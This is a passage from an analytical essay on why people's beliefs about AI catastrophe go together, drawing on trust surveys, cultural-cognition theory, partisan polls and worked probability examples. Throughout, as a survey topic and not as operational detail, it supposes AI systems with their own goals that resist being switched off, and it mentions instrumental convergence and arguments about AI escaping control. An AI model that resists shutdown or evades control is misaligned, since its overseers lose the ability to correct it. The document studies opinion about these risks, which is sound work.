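People who trusted AI, companies or governments tended to trust the other two as well. Trust in AI correlated at .67 with trust in companies (45% shared variance) and at .39 with trust in governments (15%). The table shows how each kind of trust was related to perceived risk and to views on policy. The policies were slowing AI development, through public campaigns or regulation, and banning sentient AI, smarter-than-human AI and the data centres that could train it.

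| | Correlation with perceived risk | Correlation with support for slowing AI | Effect on support for slowing AI | Effect on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | −.12 | −.05 | .23 | .20 |
| Trust in companies | −.39 | −.41 | −.27 | −.11 |
| Trust in AI | −.43 | −.46 | −.37 | −.39 |

The last two columns come from a regression that estimates the effect of each kind of trust, holding constant the other two kinds, demographics and exposure to AI. An effect of .23 means that people one standard deviation higher in trust are, on average, .23 standard deviations higher in support.

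Trust in governments has almost no correlation with support for slowing AI but a clearly positive effect in the regression. This happens because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies, and people who trust companies tend to oppose a slowdown. The two influences roughly cancel out until the regression separates them. With just these two kinds of trust, the effect of trust in governments is

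$$\beta_G = \frac{r_G - r_C\,r_{GC}}{1 - r_{GC}^2} = \frac{-.05 - (-.41)(.50)}{1 - .50^2} \approx .21$$

Here $r_G$ and $r_C$ are the correlations of support for slowing AI with trust in governments and with trust in companies, and $r_{GC}$ is the correlation between the two kinds of trust. So among people who trust companies equally, those who trust governments more tend to favour a slowdown more, presumably because they think governments could carry it out.

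Adding perceived risk to the regression raises the explained variance from 28% to 46% for support for slowing AI and from 20% to 46% for support for bans. Perceived risk has a larger effect than any kind of trust, at .49 for slowing AI and .59 for bans. The effect of trust in companies on support for bans disappears, which would make sense if trusting companies mainly makes people think AI is safer. Bullock and colleagues note that they could not test cause and effect.

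The column on perceived risk is the most relevant to why beliefs go together. By a calculation from the published correlations, the three kinds of trust together explain about 22% of the variance in perceived risk. Age, sex and nine personality traits explained less, 14% of the variance in attitudes to AI, in the American sample of Stein and colleagues. But part of the 22% may be an artefact of the questions.

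### Does distrust breed worry?

In the AIMS survey, people who distrusted governments saw slightly more risk from AI, but by the same calculation, this link disappears among people with equal trust in companies and in AI. With the three-question measure, the link reverses, to about .12.

In 2023, people who distrusted companies tended to worry more about AI, presumably because they expected reckless companies to release dangerous systems. But distrust can also make people worry less. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise how powerful the technology is, and Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story that the industry imposed. Anyone who agrees will dismiss an AI company's warnings.

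Distrust of AI companies can leave a person more or less worried about an AI catastrophe than someone who trusts them, depending on how much the companies' warnings sway the trusting person. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe a 2% chance, then hears the head of an AI company warn of one. If they think such a warning is four times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, their estimate rises to about 7.5%. A second person distrusts the companies and starts at 4%, because they think reckless developers double the risk. They stay at 4% after the warning, because they think executives would issue it anyway to impress investors, so they end up less worried than the first person. If the first person had thought the warning only 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, their estimate would have risen only to about 3%, and the distrustful person would be more worried.

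The effect also depends on which danger a survey asks about. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published on the website of the campaign Pull The Plug, the writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) dismisses talk of extinction as "criti-hype" and worries about everyday harms such as copyright theft. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. Critics like these would probably agree with the AIMS statement that AI may harm people in the USA and reject the one on extinction, and averaging the four statements hides this difference. Across all respondents, the average was 3.86 for extinction and 5.07 for harm to future generations, on a scale where 4 is neutral.

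Most of the public doesn't seem to share the critics' view of the warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. About two thirds saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. We can't tell from those totals whether distrust lowers worry. The two groups add up to about 92%, so everyone who suspected a stunt might belong to the less worried third. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 17% of all adults would hold both. A direct test would compare people who suspect a stunt with people who don't, first on extinction and then on harms such as fraud and job losses. If distrust lowers some worries and raises others, people who suspect a stunt should be less worried about extinction but at least as worried about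 the other harms.

Other polls suggest that people worry about whoever controls AI as well as about AI itself. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll in which respondents had little confidence in either political party to manage the technology. People don't distrust all institutions equally. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide on its development, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies.

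People's response to a warning also depends on who gives it. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's report, the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In September 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea, according to Landymore. Trusting these companies now gives a person a reason to believe the danger is real, so the correlation of −.39 between trust in companies and perceived risk in the AIMS survey may since have shrunk or changed sign.

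### Questions that restate the attitude

A predictor is circular when it measures part of what it is supposed to explain. The AIMS survey counts the belief that AI's creators can control all its future versions as trust in companies. But anyone who believes this has already answered the crux about switching AI off, and the survey question closely resembles Field's statement that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave. Similarly, people who think robots may harm them are unlikely to say that they trust robots. The correlation of −.43 between trust in AI and perceived risk could therefore reflect one opinion measured twice.

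Even a little overlap between an index and an outcome can produce a large correlation. If an index averages three unrelated answers with the same spread, and one of them duplicates the outcome, the index will correlate with the outcome at $1/\sqrt{3}$, or .58. In the AIMS survey, the two questions about AI's creators allowed only "no", "not sure" or "yes", which Bullock and colleagues scored as 1, 4 and 7. These answers are more spread out than ratings on a seven-point scale, so they count for more in the average.

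The survey by Palm and colleagues contains questions with and without this problem. The table gives rough correlations, calculated from their regression results.

| Statement | Mentions AI? | Worry about AI | Support for developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science overcomes almost any problem | No | −.16 | .21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | Yes | .21 | −.07 |
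| Silicon Valley should be free to innovate while planning for AI's side effects | Yes | −.16 | .35 |

The highest figure, .35, is for the link between two questions about whether AI development should go ahead, so it does little to explain why people want it to. The question about science doesn't mention AI, so it is better evidence of a general disposition, but its links are modest.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about trust in general. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) asked 14,239 people in seven countries how much confidence they had in their government and in technology companies, without mentioning AI. Neither kind of confidence significantly predicted agreement that AI requires regulation, whereas seeing AI as a risk did. A strong link would have shown up in a sample this large. However, the analysis compared people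 with similar views of the risk, so general trust could still affect how risky people think AI is. Support for regulation is also a poor guide to belief in catastrophe, since Engagious found that people supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

General trust did affect who people wanted to write the rules for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg had each respondent compare nine pairs of proposed rules. Those with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for rules written by governments, while those with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker one.

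Researchers can also observe what people do instead of asking what they trust. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a choice between taking two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI had predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% to 45% of people took only the second box in the first two experiments, compared with 15% to 26% when a random device had decided what was in it. Those who took only the second box didn't report liking AI more than the others did or rate its predictions as more accurate, so the choice is an imperfect measure of faith in AI.

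Still, the experiment suggests that treating AI as powerful is different from liking it. "I trust chatbots" could mean that chatbots work well or that they are safe. Someone who thinks AI works extremely well may have more reason to fear it, since a competent AI with the wrong goals would be harder to stop.

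## People differ in political worldview

Politics could affect what people believe about AI as well as whom they trust to run it. Someone who thinks big companies have too much power may be quick to believe those companies are building something deadly. Someone who thinks governments interfere too much may suspect officials of exaggerating the danger to gain control over business. Both would answer several cruxes in ways that suit their politics, without reasoning from one answer to the next.

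### Cultural theory and cultural cognition

The best-known version of this idea is in *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. People can't worry about every danger, and Douglas and Wildavsky argued that they choose the ones they can blame on a social order they dislike. Someone who dislikes big business will worry about pollution, because factories cause it, while someone who thinks society has lost its respect for authority will worry about crime.

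If worries about different hazards come from the same worldview, they should go together. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) found in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* that Americans who worried more about AI also saw dangerous driving as a bigger problem where they live. But a general sense that the world is dangerous would produce the same pattern.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, developed the theory into a research programme called "cultural cognition" and proposed a mechanism for it. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but they can lose their friends' respect by holding an opinion those friends reject. People therefore have an incentive to believe what their group believes, and they do so by looking harder for faults in evidence against the group's view. In one experiment, Kahan and colleagues described a fictional scientist with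 excellent credentials and varied whether he thought climate change was a serious risk. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when he held the view that prevails among people with their values.

Cultural cognition is an appealing explanation of beliefs about AI because most of the disagreement is about facts, and it explains how values could cause such disagreements. For example, opponents of the death penalty usually also think that it fails to deter murder, although whether it is moral and whether it deters murder are separate questions. Similarly, people who resent AI companies might come to take the worried side on every crux.

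### What each worldview should predict about AI

Kahan measures worldviews on two axes. The axis from hierarchy to equality covers whether a person thinks society should allot authority, wealth and duties by rank and role, or share them evenly. The axis from individualism to community covers whether a person thinks people should look after themselves without interference, or that society should look after its members and may limit their freedom to do so. Most people are in the middle of both axes, but the ends combine into four types. The table gives the opinions that follow most naturally from each type.

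| Worldview | AI companies | Regulation | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy and individualism | They have earned their success | Against | Doubtful, an excuse to control business |
| Hierarchy and community | Upstarts with no respect for religion, family or nation | For, if established authorities are in charge | Plausible, as a punishment for arrogance |
| Equality and individualism | Too powerful, but so is the state | Against rules that protect big companies | Doubtful, an excuse for secrecy and surveillance |
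| Equality and community | They enrich a few at everyone's expense | For | Plausible, as a result of greed |

The column on extinction is much less certain than the others, because it is less clear whom extinction by AI would discredit. Pollution makes factory owners look bad however people describe it. But egalitarians could blame billionaires for endangering everyone or, like the critics who call warnings of doom a sales pitch, for inventing the danger. Individualists could dismiss the warnings as a pretext for regulation or fear a government armed with superhuman AI.

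Cultural theory should best predict people's views on harms with an obvious culprit, such as discrimination. It should do worst on catastrophe, because it can explain either answer there and so doesn't predict one.

### The 2021 study of conservatives

Before chatbots became popular, Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether politics predicts attitudes to AI. In their first study, 400 users of Amazon's crowdwork platform read a short introduction to AI, which mentioned the worry that AI could develop its own goals and hurt humans. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how risky it is to rely on AI, and how comfortable they would be relying on it, for medical diagnosis, for driving cars and in general. They also rated how conservative they were, and the main analysis used their conservatism on social rather than economic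 matters.

| Use of AI | Comfort | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | −.13 | .14 |
| Driverless cars | −.19 | .22 |
| AI in general | −.15 | .08 (could be chance) |

These are standardised coefficients, adjusted for age, sex, education and income. The plain correlations, without those adjustments, are almost the same. Conservatism explained between 1% and 4% of the variance in comfort and at most 5% of the variance in perceived risk.

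Castelo and Ward offer a different explanation from cultural theory. They argue that conservatives are more sensitive to threats of all kinds, so AI should worry them more when a mistake would be serious. In another study, of 502 people, about half considered a driverless car and the rest an AI that recommends music. More conservative people saw the car as riskier (.27, or about 7% of the variance), but conservatism had no detectable link with how risky the music AI seemed (.04). In a third study, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks, and the coefficient linking conservatism to trust on serious tasks was only −.04.

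Two further experiments come closer to testing cultural cognition, which suggests that people accept a claim more easily when it fits their values. Castelo and Ward wrote arguments for using AI in healthcare that appealed either to fairness or to values they expected conservatives to share, such as purity, tradition and patriotism. Among 188 conservatives, average support was 6.23 after the conservative text and 6.26 after the fairness text. But an anonymous 150-word text is a weak test, because on Kahan's account people also care who is speaking.

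None of the five studies asked about catastrophe. The closest question was about the risk of relying on AI in general, and participants answered it soon after reading that AI might turn on humans. Their answers to it had the weakest association with conservatism.

### Tests of values and ideology

The axes help predict attitudes to AI. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults about six policy-relevant uses of AI. Individualism and egalitarianism were both important predictors, as were general risk aversion and scepticism about technology. The survey covered the use and governance of particular systems, not extinction.

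Left–right ideology was a much weaker predictor in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey of seven countries, which measured it with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for its citizens. Ideology did not significantly predict whether people thought AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg had also expected people on the left to have a stronger preference for rules written by governments, but they found no such difference. The sample was large enough that even a correlation of .05 would probably have shown up.

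The result is less damaging to cultural theory than it looks, because Lundgren and Tallberg averaged the three answers into one score. Someone who wants equal incomes but also wants the government to leave people alone could give the most left-wing answer to one question, the most right-wing answer to another and a neutral answer to the third, and so count as centrist along with people who have no strong opinions. Pooling countries could also hide links that run in opposite directions, say if the left favours regulation in one country and the right does in another. As with trust in institutions, ideology could still affect how risky people think AI is.

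Other attitudes mattered more. People who supported international cooperation in general more strongly preferred international rules on AI, which suggests that people's specific attitudes predict their specific policy preferences better than whether they are on the left or right.

### Party and different kinds of worry

Pollsters ask about party far more often than about worldview. Party is a crude substitute, but Democrats tend to be closer than Republicans to the equality and community ends of the axes. Party also helps separate worry about social harms from belief in catastrophe.

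The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,177 Americans in February and March 2026 about the effects of technology in general. Three polls from September 2026 were about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious people think the risks are. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Trump and AI* (2026) is a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

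The last column of the table shows each gap as a correlation with party, assuming equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans and leaving out independents. A positive number means Democrats agree more.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about technology's effect on the environment | 75% | 39% | .36 | YouGov, February–March |
| Concerned about its effect on discrimination | 70% | 44% | .26 | YouGov, February–March |
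| Concerned about its effect on economic inequality | 70% | 44% | .26 | YouGov, February–March |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | .24 | YouGov, September |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | .23 | Labow |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | .09 | YouGov, February–March |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | .08 | *Trump and AI* |
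| Concerned about technology's effect on moral values | 63% | 75% | −.13 | YouGov, February–March |

Cultural theory explains partisan differences in worry about social harms well. Democrats worry more about harms that discredit markets and inherited privilege, and Republicans worry more about the decline of moral values. Republicans don't worry more than Democrats about most of these dangers, which counts against Castelo and Ward's proposal that conservatives are simply more sensitive to threats.

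Worry about jobs seems to depend less on party than worry about discrimination does. Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. A truck driver who expects to lose work to self-driving trucks has a reason to worry whatever their politics.

Party explains less than 1% of the variance in fear of human extinction. The question covered any technology, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons, but the gap between parties is similarly small on the AI question about safety and innovation.

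Under the one-factor model, a party difference of this size can't explain why beliefs about catastrophe go together. If party correlated at .09 with each of two such beliefs, it would produce a correlation of .09 × .09 between them, or less than .01. Party matters most for worries about the environment and discrimination, and even there it would produce a correlation of only about .09 between the two worries. A good measure of both axes might correlate more strongly with beliefs about catastrophe than party does, but even if it correlated twice as strongly with each, it would produce a correlation of only about .03 between them.

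### Is AI risk becoming partisan?

Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats about AI in general, but Democrats are now more concerned. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center figures in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, and by September Democrats were much more concerned about both the seriousness of the risks and the speed of development. The polls asked different questions, so the gap's growth can't be measured precisely, but its direction has clearly changed.

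The parties have moved apart mainly over what to give up for safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Politico poll thought AI might destroy humanity, but they split over whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries. President Donald Trump's voters were especially keen to keep a lead over countries such as China. People who agree about the danger from AI can therefore still disagree about the danger from China.

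Regulation is not yet a partisan issue. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters also don't agree on which party would handle AI better. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead, and a week later *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* (Rasmussen Reports) reported a significant Democratic lead. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party.

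Policies on jobs may divide voters sooner. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which optimists about AI favoured government help for workers who have to change careers. The researchers concluded that opinions on AI already align closely with political preferences. The result on career help concerns who should pay for the disruption, and someone can have a strong opinion about retraining without any view on whether AI will escape control.

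### Lasting worldviews or cues from leaders

If party differences came only from lasting worldviews, they should be fairly stable. Write the gap between the parties at time $t$ as

$$G_t = \lambda\,\Delta\theta + \kappa\,\Delta c_t$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the difference between the average worldviews of Democrats and Republicans, and $\Delta c_t$ is the difference between what the two parties' leaders say about AI at time $t$. The effects of worldviews and of leaders' statements are $\lambda$ and $\kappa$. People's basic views on equality and individual freedom change slowly, so $\Delta\theta$ barely moves in a year. If the gap grows or reverses within a year or two, the change must come mostly from leaders' statements or from a change in $\lambda$, which happens if people start to associate AI with one side.

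Growth in the gap is compatible with Kahan's theory of cultural cognition, because people can't take their group's side on AI until they know what it is, and they learn this largely from leaders and the media. But worldview would then affect whom people listen to, and leaders would decide what they hear. Politics would therefore link the beliefs largely because those who share a worldview learn from the same people, rather than because their temperament produces the beliefs by itself.

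Polls from autumn 2026 show Republicans following Trump on only some points about AI. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Trump opposes slowing AI development because China would gain an advantage. Trump's voters do care more about the race with China, and Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think that AI is moving too fast. However, in *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans put safety before innovation, while only 28% thought that Trump did. Of the same Republicans, 77% approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Trump could also be responding to his supporters, since a politician who knows that supporters fear China has a reason to talk about it.

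Opinions on AI may still be easy to change, because few people base their vote on the issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People who haven't thought much about a subject have more reason to rely on leaders they trust, so a clear split between the parties' leaders could quickly widen the gap between their voters.

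Researchers could separate the influence of party leaders from that of worldviews by interviewing the same people before and after a leader changes position. The Annenberg Public Policy Center already has a suitable panel of 1,241 people, whom it interviewed in February and March and again in June and July (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). If leaders matter most, answers should change soon after the leader's position does, especially among loyal party members who follow the news. If worldviews matter most, egalitarian Republicans should answer more like egalitarian Democrats than like other Republicans, whatever their leaders say.

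### The politics of experts

No published study appears to have compared AI experts' political views with their P(doom). The nearest evidence comes from people in the technology industry. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also surveyed 425 technology workers on an online master's course in computer science, but asked about the same six uses of AI, not about catastrophe. In YouGov's survey from February and March, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. That group would include someone who once sold software, so the result is weak evidence about AI researchers.

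Expertise might not protect people from cultural cognition. In a 2012 study, Kahan and colleagues found that the Americans with the best grasp of science and numbers were the most divided by worldview over climate change. Skilled reasoners are better at finding faults in evidence they dislike.

But politics can only explain disagreements among experts if their politics differ. Suppose that politics correlated with estimates of AI risk at .24 among the public, about the size of the party gap on whether the risks are very serious, and that experts' political views were half as spread out, as they might be if most of them lean the same way. The usual correction for a narrower range gives a correlation of

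$$r' = \frac{.24 \times .5}{\sqrt{1 + .24^2(.5^2 - 1)}} \approx .12$$

A correlation of .12 explains about 1.5% of the variance. A sample needs about 540 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, so Field's 111 respondents would be too few.

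## The beliefs support one another, and no disposition is needed

The rival explanation is that the beliefs support one another, rather than all stemming from a disposition such as trust in arguments, caution, a threat outlook, faith in institutions or political worldview. All four cruxes concern the same technology, so the answer to one is often evidence about another. An AI without goals has no reason to resist being switched off. If advanced AI arrives in five years instead of fifty, engineers have less time to learn to control it and governments have less time to pass laws. If governments respond well, they may delay its arrival. Anyone who thinks this through will end up with beliefs that go together, whatever their temperament.

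On this view, P(doom) is the result of a calculation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes each person's estimate as reflecting their views on timelines, how hard it is to align AI, and how well institutions can govern it. Growiec and Prettner calculate P(doom) from four component probabilities. They chose the values, which they call rough guesses, to reproduce experts' published estimates, from LeCun's 0% to Yampolskiy's near-certainty. One formula can therefore fit all these estimates, but that is no evidence that any of the experts reached their number this way.

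### One belief, three estimates

Suppose everyone agrees that if AI has its own goals, there is a 60% chance that people can't switch it off, and that otherwise the chance is 10%. Write $g$ for the probability that AI has its own goals. The chance that the off switch fails is then

$$s = 0.6g + 0.1(1 - g) = 0.1 + 0.5g$$

Someone who puts $g$ at 70% gets a 45% chance that the off switch fails, and someone who puts it at 20% gets a 20% chance. If both agree that a failed off switch leads to catastrophe 40% of the time, the first person's P(doom) is 18% and the second's is 8%. The first person is more worried on all three questions only because the two disagree about $g$, perhaps because one of them took a course that the other didn't.

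To stay consistent, a person who changes one belief must also change others. If the second person raises $g$ to 70%, they can keep the off switch at 20% only by lowering the 60% to about 24%, and they would need a reason for that.

If people agreed on all the conditional probabilities, their answers on goals and the off switch would correlate perfectly, but they disagree, which weakens the correlation. Suppose estimates of $g$ have a standard deviation of 20 points, which adds 10 points of spread to estimates of $s$. If unrelated opinions about off switches add another 20 points, the correlation is $10/\sqrt{10^2 + 20^2}$, or .45 (20% of the variance). That is well above the .25 that was enough for a line in Field's diagram.

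The example explains extreme views less well. Someone certain that AI will have no goals still gets a P(doom) of 4%, and someone certain that it will have goals gets 24%. The example can't produce the sceptics' 0.12% unless we change the shared assumptions. If we assume that people can always switch off an AI without goals, P(doom) becomes $0.24g$. Someone who puts $g$ at 83% then gets a P(doom) of 20%, and someone who puts it at 0.5% gets 0.12%.

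One belief could in principle account for the whole gap between the two sides of the adversarial collaboration, but the participants also disagreed about conditional probabilities. Their estimates of P(doom) stayed far apart even when they assumed that AI could evade shutdown. A defender of the inference view can answer that these estimates follow from further beliefs, for instance about how hard it is to kill everyone. But those beliefs need explaining too, and the more separate starting points the two sides need, the odder it is that each side leans the same way on all of them.

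### Tracing arguments on a podcast

Researchers can examine what people say to see how much of their disagreement follows from a few starting points. For *Why They Disagree*, Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists and technology executives often talk for two or three hours. They treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises, which come in five kinds.

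| Kind of premise | What it asserts | Example from the debate on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | Evolution gave social species a drive to dominate |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will arrive gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | Gradual progress lets engineers add guardrails as they go |
| Definitional | What something counts as | Controlling AI for ever amounts to building a "perpetual safety machine" |
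| Moral | What is good or bad | Human extinction would be bad |

Two language models extracted the chains independently, and a third compared and merged their results. The models also filled in unstated premises that the argument needed. Two people who checked a revised set of extractions found no invented content.

For the debate on extinction, the researchers paired each of 87 reassuring conclusions with each of 106 worried ones, leaving out pairs from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The researchers then used the models to list the premises on which each pair conflicted and to assess whether each conflict would disappear if the speakers settled another one first. Conflicts that would not disappear are called "roots".

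Most roots were causal claims or forecasts. Moral premises made up 11% of the roots, compared with about 17% of all premises, so the speakers seldom disagreed over values. Claims about present or past facts were also much rarer among the roots than among all premises.

The comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy best illustrates the inference view. The models found seven conflicts between them, and four followed from their disagreement about how superintelligence will emerge. LeCun expects a series of slightly smarter systems, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves. They therefore disagree about whether guardrails added along the way can keep AI safe permanently, whether engineers can reliably build in obedience, whether better AI is safer AI, and whether AI safety is more like improving a jet engine or building a perpetual motion machine. The other two root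 disagreements were about whether good AIs could defeat rogue ones, and whether people will find countermeasures in time, as they have for past technologies, when the first failure may leave no chance to recover.

The disagreement between the investor Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, looks different. Andreessen argues that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions, while Yudkowsky describes step by step how a system might escape. The models found two roots of this disagreement, and one was whether such arguments are testable. That is a dispute about what counts as evidence, and it is similar to the difference in trust that Rosenberg and colleagues noticed between sceptics and concerned participants.

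The sceptics on the podcast also had less in common than the inference view might lead us to expect. The researchers sorted the reassuring arguments into 38 lines of reasoning. Ten speakers gave the most common one, that nobody can see a near-term path to superintelligence. Four others argued that a truly intelligent system would weigh many aims and so never pursue one destructive goal. The first argument is about when superintelligence will come and the second about what it would be like, and neither supports the other. There may be many good reasons for calm, but we would see the same variety if people leaned towards calm first and then looked for reasons.

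The method can't distinguish speakers who were persuaded by an argument from speakers who felt uneasy about AI and worked out the argument afterwards. It assumes that speakers are trying to be coherent and fills in the missing links on that basis, so both would leave the same chain in the transcript. The researchers make no claim about why speakers hold their views. The study is therefore good evidence that the beliefs *can* support one another, but weak evidence that people came to hold them for that reason.

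### Design or emergence

Truong and colleagues trace the debate on extinction to the deeper question of whether complex systems behave as their designers intend or develop properties that nobody planned. LeCun takes the first view, arguing that AI will not want to dominate because nobody has an incentive to build in that desire. Yampolskiy takes the second because the makers of modern AI poorly understand the process that trains it. An earlier abstract of the paper relates this disagreement to "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions with limited knowledge and foresight. Those who expect unplanned properties think these limits are tighter.

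Whether this deeper view is a belief or a disposition depends on how far it extends. If it is only about AI, it is a belief. Evidence such as how often trained systems surprise their makers can count for or against it, and it gives a person reasons for their answers on goals and the off switch. A person can hold it about AI alone, thinking that neural networks have emergent properties while bridges behave as designed.

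A general doubt about human foresight is harder to classify. Someone with this doubt may distrust economic planning, gene editing and new financial products as well as AI. If the doubt lasts and shapes their view of each new subject before they have looked at the details, it is a disposition, even though they could state it as a belief and defend it.

The podcast gives a little support to the narrower reading. If a general outlook were behind everything, speakers should be consistently hopeful or gloomy about AI, but 174 of the 1,047 conclusions about several topics combined different attitudes. Sergey Levine, who researches robot learning, said that the current danger was unreliable systems and human misuse rather than overly capable systems. The researchers counted this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. The other five sixths had the same attitude throughout,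 though the topics in one statement are usually closely related. A proper test would need the same speakers' views on emergence in subjects other than AI, which the study doesn't cover.

### Differences in knowledge

Perhaps people differ mainly in what they know. Field suspects that many sceptical experts have not encountered the main arguments. Growiec and Prettner go further and take the survey as proof that experts disagree partly because their exposure to those arguments differs. Experts in AI are specialists, and Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert.

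The explanation fits the inference view well. A researcher who hasn't come across instrumental convergence may assume that an AI would resist the off switch only if someone had programmed it to want to survive. Learning that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on might raise their $g$ from 20% to 70%, and their other estimates would change accordingly. Researchers with the same temperament could then split into two camps because they had read different things.

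But about half of Field's respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge, although 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence. At least one in seven must therefore have accepted the worried conclusion without knowing the argument for it. A sceptic could also attribute the worry to a lack of knowledge, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about the practical side of machine learning.

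Differences in knowledge also can't explain much of the disagreement that remains once both sides know the arguments. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration learned the other side's best arguments and hardly changed their estimates. 80,000 Hours takes the lack of convergence after so much debate as a sign that some disagreements are deep-rooted.

A supporter of dispositions could also argue that they influence who reads the safety literature. Field borrows a distinction from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People with an "engineering" approach start from existing systems and ask which of their problems will get worse. People with a "philosophy" approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and will consider thought experiments that seem implausible given present technology. Someone with the philosophy approach is more likely to enjoy reading about instrumental convergence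 and to take it seriously. Familiarity with this literature would then partly reflect a taste for abstract argument that came before the belief.

The two accounts are compatible, since people can encounter an argument because of their tastes and then be persuaded by the argument itself. But they make different predictions about people who encounter it without choosing to, such as students on a compulsory course. If knowledge matters most, the course should bring the beliefs of students who like thought experiments and those who don't closer together. If taste matters most, the students who like thought experiments should change their minds, while the rest should learn the material without changing theirs.

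### Fear of other dangers

The inference view has the most difficulty explaining why fears of nuclear war and disease went together with fear of AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Whether an AI has its own goals is no evidence about nuclear war. In the worked example, someone could raise $g$ from 20% to 70% without changing their estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

The best answer is that people differ in how well they think humanity coordinates. Companies racing to build AI, laboratories handling dangerous viruses and countries building up their arsenals all face the same coordination problem, in which each gains by taking a risk that everyone shares. Suppose again that people agree on the conditional probabilities (the figures are invented) and differ only in how likely they think good coordination is.

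| Catastrophe | Chance if humanity coordinates well | Chance if it coordinates badly | Estimate of a person who gives good coordination 80% | Estimate of a person who gives it 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 20% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 8% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| Engineered pandemic | 1% | 6% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

The second person is more than twice as worried about each danger, and one belief explains all of the extra worry. The same belief also connects some of the cruxes about AI, because a person who expects companies and countries to race will expect AI sooner and safety work to lag behind. Some people do reason this way. Ten speakers in *Why They Disagree* argued that technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology, grow faster than people's wisdom and ability to oversee them.

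Other speakers drew the opposite connection. Five argued that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change are more credible threats than an AI takeover and deserve attention first. Five argued that advanced AI could protect humanity from such threats, so for them greater danger from other sources strengthens the case for building AI. Inference alone therefore makes the fears rise together only if more people reason from poor coordination than from the hope that AI will protect them.

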